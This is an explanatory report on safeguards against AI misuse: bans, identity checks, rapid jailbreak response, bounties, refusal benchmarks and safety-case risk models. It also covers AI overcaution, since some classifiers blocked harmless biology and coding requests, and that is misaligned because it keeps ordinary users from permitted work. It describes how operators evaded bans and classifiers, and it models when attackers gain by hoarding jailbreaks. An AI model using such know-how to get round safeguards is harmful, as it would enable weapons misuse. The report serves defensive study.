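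In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the platform's location, and alerted other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using new subscriptions under new identities.

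The classifier had blocked every exchange about that application, so in this case a safeguard on individual requests worked better than the bans. But the classifier didn't stop Claude from later helping to edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

Larger organisations can replace accounts in bulk. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning for training Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly switched to a second set. Copying a model differs from building a weapon, but the networks that supply such accounts often serve several customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after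 a ban.

Some attackers don't open accounts at all. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that a company's software uses to reach a model. The hacker's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners, so a ban would have hit the victims first. Other people reach a model through resellers, who put many customers behind one account. One such account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one customer used it to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

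Identity checks should make all this harder, and Anthropic can now require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Greenblatt's plan was stricter and would have required a passport from everyone who wanted the biology model. But even a passport check can't show that the person who opened the account is the one using it. Anthropic describes criminals who, as part of wider fraud and phishing, tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions.

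The threat of prosecution also has limits. Many of the people in Anthropic's cases were in China, Russia or Yemen, where a referral to the FBI is unlikely to lead to an arrest. Identity checks and bans probably work best against a lone novice living where the police will follow up, and worst against a government-backed group.

### Conversations the developer doesn't keep

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their conversations. Classifiers can still screen each request as it arrives, but the developer can't later compare one week's questions with the next or find out who else has used a newly discovered jailbreak.

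The virologists' platform sent its customers' traffic through a service of this kind, and they kept reaching Claude that way after the bans. The blocked grant application would normally have gone through the platform too, so its discovery may have been partly luck. Anthropic now argues that it can't safely offer advanced biological help without keeping some data and checking who its users are and where they work.

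Hospitals, law firms and companies with trade secrets have good reasons to want their data deleted. Greenblatt thought that privacy might prevent a developer from monitoring its main service, but suggested that people should learn not to expect privacy when they use powerful models, just as they don't when they email a contractor. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, mentions the milder option of reporting broad patterns of misuse without letting staff examine any individual's data. That could reveal a new kind of abuse, but a reviewer will usually need to read what someone wrote before banning them or calling the police.

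### Researchers who look like attackers

A mistaken ban could harm a scientist more than a mistaken refusal, which withholds only one answer. Under Greenblatt's plan, a scientist banned by mistake could permanently lose access and face an FBI investigation, and their close associates might lose access for a while too.

Suppose a virologist sends 40 queries every working day, or about 10,000 a year, and the monitors wrongly flag 0.1% of them. Reviewers will then look at about ten of these queries each year. If reviewers misjudge 1% of the harmless queries flagged to them, the virologist has almost a 10% chance of a wrongful ban every year. The real risk could easily be higher, because a virologist's ordinary questions look more suspicious than most people's.

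Anthropic's biology cases show how difficult these judgements are. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. Two of the cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. The biology classifier let most of that work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned these researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries. If they had done the same work in a supported country, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the research itself justified a ban.

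Strict enforcement could also drive away customers. As one reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out, a student who engineers viral DNA to make vaccines might pay more for a competitor's model with a lower risk of a ban. Approving researchers in advance would ease the problem, and Anthropic has concluded that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Greenblatt proposed a similar separate service in 2024. Such programmes would also give the most powerful help to the people best able to misuse it, so the developer would still need to monitor them.

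### What published bans leave out

Companies now publish a lot about the misuse they catch. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers China-linked accounts that produced political content under false identities. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

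These reports don't show what share of misuse the companies caught. If Anthropic catches 99% of the accounts that people use for cyberattacks, then 832 bans mean it missed about eight, but if it catches 1%, it missed more than 82,000. An increase in bans could mean either better detection or more misuse.

Users who get caught are probably not typical of those who attempt misuse. The accounts in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed the operators' own security precautions. Anthropic notes that actors who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones make their requests look harmless. A careful group would be more dangerous and less likely to appear in a threat report.

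Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a ban that appears to end an operation may only remove one of its tools. The Russian campaign in the October report ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for produced much of the centre's material themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so they could carry on without ChatGPT.

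A lack of cases is weak evidence too. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. The models' stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, and at least one Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's hacking skills gave up on Fable because of them. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

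Controlled tests would be more informative. O'Gara suggested a simulation in which a company with a fixed budget for human review has to find 100 malicious queries among a trillion. A developer could also run Greenblatt's red-team exercise on its live service without warning the reviewers, then publish how many teams the reviewers caught and how far each had got by then.

Developers could use their existing records to roughly estimate how many abusive accounts they have. Suppose investigators following outside tips find 100 abusive accounts, 40 of which the automated monitors had already flagged. This would suggest that the monitors catch about 40% of abusive accounts, so if they had flagged 400 in total, there would be around 1,000 overall. That estimate would be too low if the best-hidden users escape both the monitors and the investigators, which seems likely.

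## Can a jailbreak be fixed before it does serious harm?

Banning an attacker doesn't stop other people who know the jailbreak from using it. Developers therefore also try to block the jailbreak itself, usually by training their classifiers to recognise it. In this approach, called rapid response, developers find new jailbreaks after release and update the safeguards before many people can use those jailbreaks.

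### The chain of delays

Someone finds a technique, the developer learns of it, the developer trains a fix, and then the developer tests the fix and installs it. If an attacker starts using the technique on day 0, the fix arrives in time only if

time until the developer learns of it + time to train a fix + time to test and install it < time the attacker needs.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, but installing it in the live service can take days. Overall, Anthropic expects that it can often fix a vulnerability within 1 to 10 days. Fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months, because Anthropic might have to invent a new kind of defence.

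Suppose an attacker needs eight weeks of help, the length of the Active Site laboratory trial. If the developer learns of the jailbreak after two weeks and takes ten days to fix it, the attacker loses access on day 24, less than halfway through. If the developer learns of it after seven weeks, the fix arrives on day 59, three days too late. An attack as fast as the three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems would probably be over before any fix was in place, even if the developer learned of the jailbreak immediately.

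### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this approach in *Rapid Response*. People had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of their release, so the team proposed that developers expect jailbreaks and focus on blocking each one quickly. They protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models with a classifier that read each request before the model did, and gave the defence one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak.

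One example is too little to train a classifier on, so for each type the team had another AI model make 1,000 attempts to write similar jailbreaks aimed at other harmful requests. They call this step jailbreak proliferation. They trained the classifier on the results and on ordinary requests from ChatGPT users, so that it would also learn what to allow.

Afterwards, the success rate of new attacks of the same six types fell by a factor of more than 240. The team also tested altered versions of each type, to imitate attackers who change a technique after a fix, and the success rate of these fell by a factor of more than 15. Of the five defences they compared, retraining the classifier worked best. Text-matching rules written by an AI model also worked well against the original types, but much less well against the altered versions.

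Averaged over original and altered attacks, the success rate was 12% when the classifier was given only repeated copies of the single example, and about 1.3% when it was given the full set. Even 1.3% could be too high against a persistent attacker, who would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

According to Peng and colleagues, rapid response could prevent real misuse only if the developer discovers a jailbreak before malicious users exploit it and then updates the safeguards quickly. Each failure also has to do limited harm, since a fix is useless if the first dangerous answer was enough to cause a disaster. Rapid response should therefore work better against an attacker who needs a long series of exchanges. It should also work better if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor before using it for anything dangerous.

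The experiment tested only how well the fix worked. It assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards by analysing the model's answers, so it gives no evidence about how long it would take to discover them.

### Later tests

Anthropic tried the same method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its earlier classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and tested the retrained classifier on the later half. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than one that uses prepared variations, because real attackers wrote the later prompts. But those attackers were responding to the earlier classifiers, and someone facing the new one would have seen which prompts failed and tried something else.

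A jailbreak detector gets worse over time if it isn't updated. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When the team retrained it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

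Retraining of this kind works only if jailbreaks change gradually, because a detector that mistakes a completely new attack for a harmless request will learn to treat it as harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that extracts a suspected jailbreak from a request, combines it with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall, more than the retrained detector, but it caught some new attacks that the detector had missed. The team assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, and they took their jailbreaks from public collections. The results therefore apply better to people who copy jailbreaks than to a careful attacker who invents one.

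The fastest published updates are to a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor has updated it since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming each new threat and collecting examples. AI agents then write and check about 4,000 training examples, retrain the classifier and decide whether it is good enough to release. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other one after the system failed twice.

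Those times don't include how long a threat went unnoticed. Sangfor's staff need at least 30 examples of a threat before an update starts. A bank will soon supply them if its customers keep sending the same sort of forbidden request, but one person with a private jailbreak may not. Sangfor's threats also included gambling and misinformation, and its system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so long conversations about weapons could be much harder to deal with.

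### How developers find out

A developer can't train on a jailbreak it has never seen. Anthropic searches for jailbreaks in past conversations, hires companies to watch public forums and black markets, and runs a bug bounty. Government testers also help. Anthropic says one of the testers' automated systems turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which the company then used to improve its safeguards.

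In May 2025, Anthropic's bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak that obtained help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The four people who finished Anthropic's earlier public challenge took about 50 hours on average. At that pace, the top reward would be about $520 an hour. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was doubling its top reward for a universal biological jailbreak to $50,000 and turning a temporary bounty into an ongoing programme.

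Someone planning a catastrophe is unlikely to hand over a working technique for any reward, so a bounty helps against that person only if somebody else finds the same technique and reports it. In 2025, Anthropic considered this likely enough to treat private jailbreaks as a lesser risk. An attacker would have to find a technique well before all the bounty hunters, red teams and people who post jailbreaks online. A technique for sale on the black market would stay secret only if no buyer revealed it, even for the reward. The argument is reasonable for techniques that many people could discover, but weaker when the attackers have rare skills.

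Anthropic also expected that a highly effective public universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. A novice who needs help throughout an eight-week project would then have it on only about 6 to 11 of the 56 days. Someone who needs help for one afternoon could wait until a jailbreak is available, which might happen within a week or two.

Many outsiders who find a jailbreak have nowhere to report it. In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step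 instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Researchers who want to report weapons jailbreaks to OpenAI or Anthropic have to apply, and those who are accepted have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that a researcher who has signed one may not be free to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The second company might then never learn of the problem, even if the first fixes it in a day.

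Developers set their own timetables, so outsiders can't make them act faster. Understaffed safety teams may explain some of the developers' silence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that developers also stay silent for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. The two critics reply that developers can already block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments support the critics when the attacks are variations on a known technique. Google's argument is stronger for fundamental weaknesses, which even Anthropic expects to take weeks or months to fix.

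Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year and notify every affected developer at once. Researchers could publish their findings after a limited period, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each developer took to fix its model. The coordination centre CERT/CC has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Published repair times would be especially useful because outsiders now mostly have to rely on the developers' own estimates.

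Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction for cybersecurity. Its reporting programme for Claude Fable 5 lets anyone submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement and also tell other affected companies, although it doesn't pay for reports. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also announced a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock.

### Attackers who wait

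An attacker who finds a jailbreak can save it for later. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, presents a simple mathematical model of when an attacker would gain more by waiting. A private jailbreak becomes more valuable as AI models improve, because it unlocks more capable help. But it may stop working in the meantime, perhaps because the developer improves its classifiers or somebody else reports the same technique.

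Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, meaning that its chance of still working halves every h months. Let τ be the time AI capabilities take to double, and suppose that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is its value if it does. After a wait of Δ months, the value is growing at a rate of 1/(τ + Δ) per month, while the chance is shrinking at a rate of (ln 2)/h. Waiting pays until these rates are equal, so the best wait is

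Δ* = h/(ln 2) − τ,

or zero if that comes out negative. The post takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 0 | About 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
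| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker should wait 13 months before using it. By then it will more likely than not have stopped working, but if it still works, it will be worth about four times as much. On average, waiting nearly doubles its value. If the half-life is below about three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak straight away.

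A jailbreak with a three-month half-life has roughly a one-in-five chance of failing each month. Jailbreaks shared on cybercrime forums last only days or a week, so nobody would gain by saving one for later. Private techniques may last much longer. The post cites an estimate that secret flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years, but jailbreaks probably don't last that long, because developers replace models and classifiers far more often.

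If capable attackers are saving their jailbreaks for stronger models, the attacks that developers see today make safeguards look stronger than they are. Bounties and frequent updates could shorten a jailbreak's half-life, which would make waiting less attractive. Attackers would then use their jailbreaks sooner, on weaker models, and developers would have a chance to notice them. But monitoring can't find a jailbreak that nobody is using, so until an attacker uses it, the developer can only hope that someone else reports it or that a general improvement happens to block it.

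The post offers no direct evidence that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. The assumption that a jailbreak steadily grows in value also fits a criminal seeking profit better than someone planning a single catastrophe. A jailbreak might be almost worthless to the second person until a model can supply the step their plan is missing. Once a model can, they would have little reason to wait and risk losing the jailbreak.

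### Scores that go out of date

The BioTIER refusal scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least one other model changed after release. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) compared results from May and 2 July, and SecureBio later published results for October and November.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
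| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

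Between May and July, the share of hazardous requests answered changed by at least 12 percentage points for three of the four models tested, and it rose for two of those three. A customer or regulator who relied on the May figure for GPT-5.5 would have expected it to answer about a third of these requests, but by July it was answering nearly half. SecureBio traced the autumn changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 to their outer filters, as it had with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

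BioTIER contains no jailbreaks, so these results can't show whether a developer fixed a particular technique.

### The cost to ordinary users

A hurried fix may block harmless requests that resemble the attack. When Anthropic tested rapid response on its red-team data, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. If ten successive fixes each added the same 3.6 points, the classifier would block more than half of those questions. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 to stop one reported jailbreak also flagged more harmless coding requests.

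The strictest models in the BioTIER tests tended to answer the fewest harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous requests, the highest share among 52 models, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share. Most of the harmless questions it refused were close to dangerous topics, so biologists would probably notice the restrictions more than other users.

Better protection doesn't always mean refusing this many harmless requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more hazardous requests in July than in May but answered almost as many harmless ones. Ming and colleagues reduced both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests by training on harmless requests that looked like attacks. Sangfor's original classifier had blocked 67% of harmless requests written in one jailbreak style. The update cut that to 1.7% while still catching about 98% of harmful requests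 in that style.

But writing and checking such examples takes up about half of a typical 16-hour update in Sangfor's system. During a serious attack, a developer might reasonably install a crude fix at once and refine it later. The change in Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that refinement can be quick, since its filters became much less restrictive within a week and the model still refused almost every hazardous request.

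## How can these factors be combined into one risk estimate?

Refusals, bans and fixes all delay an attacker. Someone who spends three months getting past them has three months less to work on a weapon, and may give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could turn that delay into an estimate of expected harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Because the developer can't argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous, the developer has to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, T, which might be measured in deaths or dollars a year.

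Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red teams can already measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. A combined risk estimate is meant to relate the two.

### AISI's five steps

The safety case follows a procedure from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025:

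1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers off the service and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear after release.
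5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

The last step is difficult if the requirement is vague. In May 2025, Anthropic required itself to put "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely paths to a weapon. That could mean ten hours of jailbreaking or ten weeks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one way to choose such a number before testing begins.

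### Measuring the delay

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole path to an attack. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to the test. Red-team members then try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). This produces a curve for each member, showing how many requests they had gotten fulfilled after a given amount of time.

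Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be better at jailbreaking than the attackers it represents. Those attackers are novices, defined as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them more if they reveal more risk, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might not want to delay a release. They can also search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on the black market, as a novice might.

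During the test, the developer tells these people when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. Actually banning them would waste much of their time and teach the developer little about jailbreaks. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a contractor works for 40 hours, would have been banned three times and would need 20 hours to replace each account, the recorded time is 100 hours.

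The developer also has to imitate its own rapid response to jailbreaks during red-teaming. A red-team member who finds a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request in an afternoon, while a novice in the middle of a project can use only a few answers a day and may lose the jailbreak overnight. In the example, the developer therefore updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

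A refusal rate affects the final risk estimate only by delaying the attacker. If a model refuses 99.9% of attempts, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one answer. A program that sends one attempt a second would take about 17 minutes. If the developer bans each account after 100 attempts and a replacement takes a week to get, the same answer would take nine or ten weeks. With a reusable jailbreak, the attacker does the work once and gets later answers with little extra effort.

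### From delay to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues call the next step an uplift model, meaning a calculation rather than an AI model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year, counting only people who spend more than two weeks on one;
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt;
- t is the time an attacker invests;
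- f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how common each length of attempt is;
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds.

The integral runs from zero to infinity and gives the average chance of success across all attackers.

The developer calculates R with different versions of p(t). The curve p_none applies if nobody releases the assistant, p_pre applies if the developer releases it without safeguards, and p_post applies if the developer releases it with them. The uplift from the protected assistant is

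U = R_post − R_none.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring uplift should become standard practice in AI safety. Clymer and colleagues' formula for R_none contains p_pre, but their definitions call for p_none. This must be a misprint, because subtracting the risk of the unprotected assistant would make almost any safeguarded assistant appear to reduce the danger.

Safeguards enter the calculation by shifting the success curve to the right:

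p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of harmful requests the assistant has fulfilled for the attacker, Q is the number a novice would make per month with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the total time the attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled. For example, a novice who makes 100 requests a month would need three months for 300 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another three months, the novice reaches the same chance of success after six months instead of three.

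Only E(r) comes from the red team. Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none, and they use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. The dollar costs that Timm and colleagues measured could help a developer estimate E(r), but they couldn't replace the other inputs.

### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten novices a year attempt an attack. Half of them spend three months on it, 30% spend six months and 20% spend a year. Each novice needs three months to get past the safeguards, but only has to do this once, and makes no other progress during that time.

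| Time invested | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 12 months | 20% | 1% | 6% | 4.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.035 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

With only three groups of attackers, the integral becomes a weighted average. Someone who invests a year has nine useful months left after evading the safeguards, and the unprotected model would give them a 4.5% chance of success in nine months. The expected number of successes with the protected model is therefore

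10 × (50% × 0% + 30% × 1% + 20% × 4.5%) = 0.12.

That is one success about every eight years, compared with one every four years without safeguards and one every 29 years without the model. The safeguards reduce the uplift by about 62%, from 0.225 successes a year to 0.085. The developer would multiply these figures by D to get expected harm.

The safeguards stop everyone who gives up after three months, but they reduce the most patient attackers' chance of success by only a quarter. Those attackers make up a fifth of the total and account for three-quarters of the remaining successes. If half the attackers spent a year and only 20% spent three months, the same safeguards would remove about 45% of the uplift instead of 62%.

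A delay that grew with the number of requests would be more effective against patient people. If evading the safeguards doubled the time needed for every request, someone who worked for a year would make only six months' progress, and their chance of success would fall to 3%.

An average delay can be as misleading as an average refusal rate. If every attacker needs three months to find a jailbreak, the expected number of successes is 0.12 a year. If half find one immediately and the other half need six months, the average delay is still three months, but the expected number rises to 0.16, because the shorter delay adds more successes than the longer one removes. A developer that used only the average would underestimate the risk, which is a good reason to keep a separate curve for each member of the red team.

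The formula can also overstate the benefit of safeguards. With a nine-month delay, it gives 0.02 expected successes a year, fewer than if the model didn't exist. That could be true only if attackers wasted months on jailbreaking when they would have done better with textbooks and the internet. A cautious developer would use whichever success curve was higher, which in this case would make the uplift zero instead of negative.

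### When everyone gets the jailbreak

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, the delay falls to zero and the expected number of successes eventually returns to 0.26 a year. The uplift is then more than two and a half times what it was with working safeguards.

The rise takes time because the attackers still have work to do. People who have already spent three months evading the safeguards gain nothing from the new jailbreak, while those who have just started gain the most but won't finish for months. The next table continues the example, assuming that attackers succeed or fail at the end of their attempts and that their chances of success rise linearly between the values above.

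| Months since the jailbreak became public | Expected successes, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.26 |

Clymer and colleagues ran many simulations of this kind with their own example numbers. They started attacks at random times, made the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day and tracked the risk afterwards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The imaginary developer has promised to respond within one month, so it would have two months to spare. If it couldn't fix the safeguards in time, it would restrict access to the assistant.

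The three-month figure depends on the example numbers and on how close the risk already was to the threshold. In the table above, the developer would also have three months if the threshold were 0.17 successes a year. If the threshold were 0.13, the developer would have less than three weeks, so a one-month response would be too slow.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary. Anthropic estimates that many fixes take up to ten days, well within that limit, but its *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that fixes for jailbreaks the company had learned of privately took longer than it had hoped. A developer that promised to respond within a month would therefore have to be willing to withdraw a popular product while still looking for a fix.

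The simulation pessimistically treats a jailbroken assistant as equal to an unprotected one. Anthropic's limited tests suggest that most of the jailbreaks it has found make the model less capable, sometimes much less. But the simulation also optimistically assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. If the news doubled the number of attempts in the example to 20 a year, the expected number of successes would eventually reach 0.52.

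### Novices, experts and fast attacks

The safety case covers only novices following one path to harm. The developer has to show separately that the assistant couldn't push the risk above the threshold in any other way. That would be hard to show for a skilled group that needs only one answer.

Suppose such a group makes one attempt every ten years, and one jailbroken answer raises its chance of success from 10% to 30%. That adds 0.02 successes a year, about a quarter of the uplift from novices who have to get past the safeguards. But if the skilled group's weapon did ten times as much damage as a novice's, the group's uplift would add more than twice as much expected harm as that of all the novices combined.

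Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests could cause serious harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open question. If an attack took three days, nearly all the extra risk from a public jailbreak would arrive within three days, and a response after a month would only prevent later attacks. The safety case therefore can't cover the fastest cyberattacks.

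Anthropic makes a similar assumption about biological weapons in its February report. It expects non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that keep working without making the model less capable. It hasn't ruled out that a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. In that case, Anthropic still thinks its classifiers would reduce the risk, but it is less confident about how much.

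*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) contains another simple calculation, in which an attacker must complete several steps in sequence. If safeguards halve the chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all ten steps falls by a factor of about 1,000. This makes safeguards look much more effective than they do in the illustrative calculation, where a three-month delay removes 62% of the uplift.

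The factor of 1,000 holds only if each step is a separate obstacle, which it isn't for someone with a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* presents the calculation as an illustration, not a precise estimate. For the threat Anthropic worries about most, it seems more realistic to assume a delay that the attacker may have to overcome only once.

### Do attempts have to be independent?

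Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. This assumption matters less if the developer wants only the expected number of successes. Ten attempts with a 1.2% chance each give an average of 0.12 successes, whether or not the attackers tend to succeed together. If attackers share methods, catastrophes are more likely to come in clusters, but the average stays the same unless each attacker's chance of success also changes.

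A shared jailbreak raises each attacker's chance of success. If attackers had a jailbreak for one full year in every ten and faced working safeguards the rest of the time, the average would be about 0.134 successes a year. That is only slightly above the 0.12 expected with working safeguards, even though the risk more than doubles in the year with the jailbreak. A developer that committed to staying below 0.15 would therefore do so on average but far exceed that limit while a jailbreak was public. The safety case avoids this problem by requiring a response before the current risk crosses the threshold.

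The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is harder to defend because, with a capable assistant, people might attempt an attack they would otherwise have thought impossible. If the assistant's release doubled the number of attempts from ten to 20, the protected model would lead to 0.24 expected successes a year. Subtracting the original 0.035 leaves an uplift of 0.205, almost as much as the unprotected model produced with ten attempts. Clymer and colleagues say some of their assumptions are false but that a developer could make all of them cautious, in this case by assuming more attempts with the protected assistant.

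Too much caution can also make the estimate far too high. If a developer doubled each of five numbers that it multiplies together, its estimate would be 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

### Are the safeguards in the test the ones in use?

The safety case also assumes that the safeguards stay in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on some traffic from contractors who gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people were involved.

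Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the incident matters most as a sign that there may be other gaps. A red team attacking the normal service would have measured the classifiers correctly but missed this route around them. In the illustrative calculation, if one novice in ten could reach a model without safeguards, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.12 to about 0.134 a year, however strong the safeguards were for everyone else.

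Mowshowitz also infers from the August report that AISI has been better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The safety case requires only that a developer's red team be better than novices. But if one group regularly finds jailbreaks that the others miss, an estimate based on the weaker testers could overstate the delay.

### How good are the numbers?

The 62% reduction in the illustrative calculation doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the damage each success would cause, because both cancel out. A developer could therefore compare two sets of safeguards without knowing either number. But it would need both to show that the remaining risk is below a threshold, and there have been too few attacks to measure them well.

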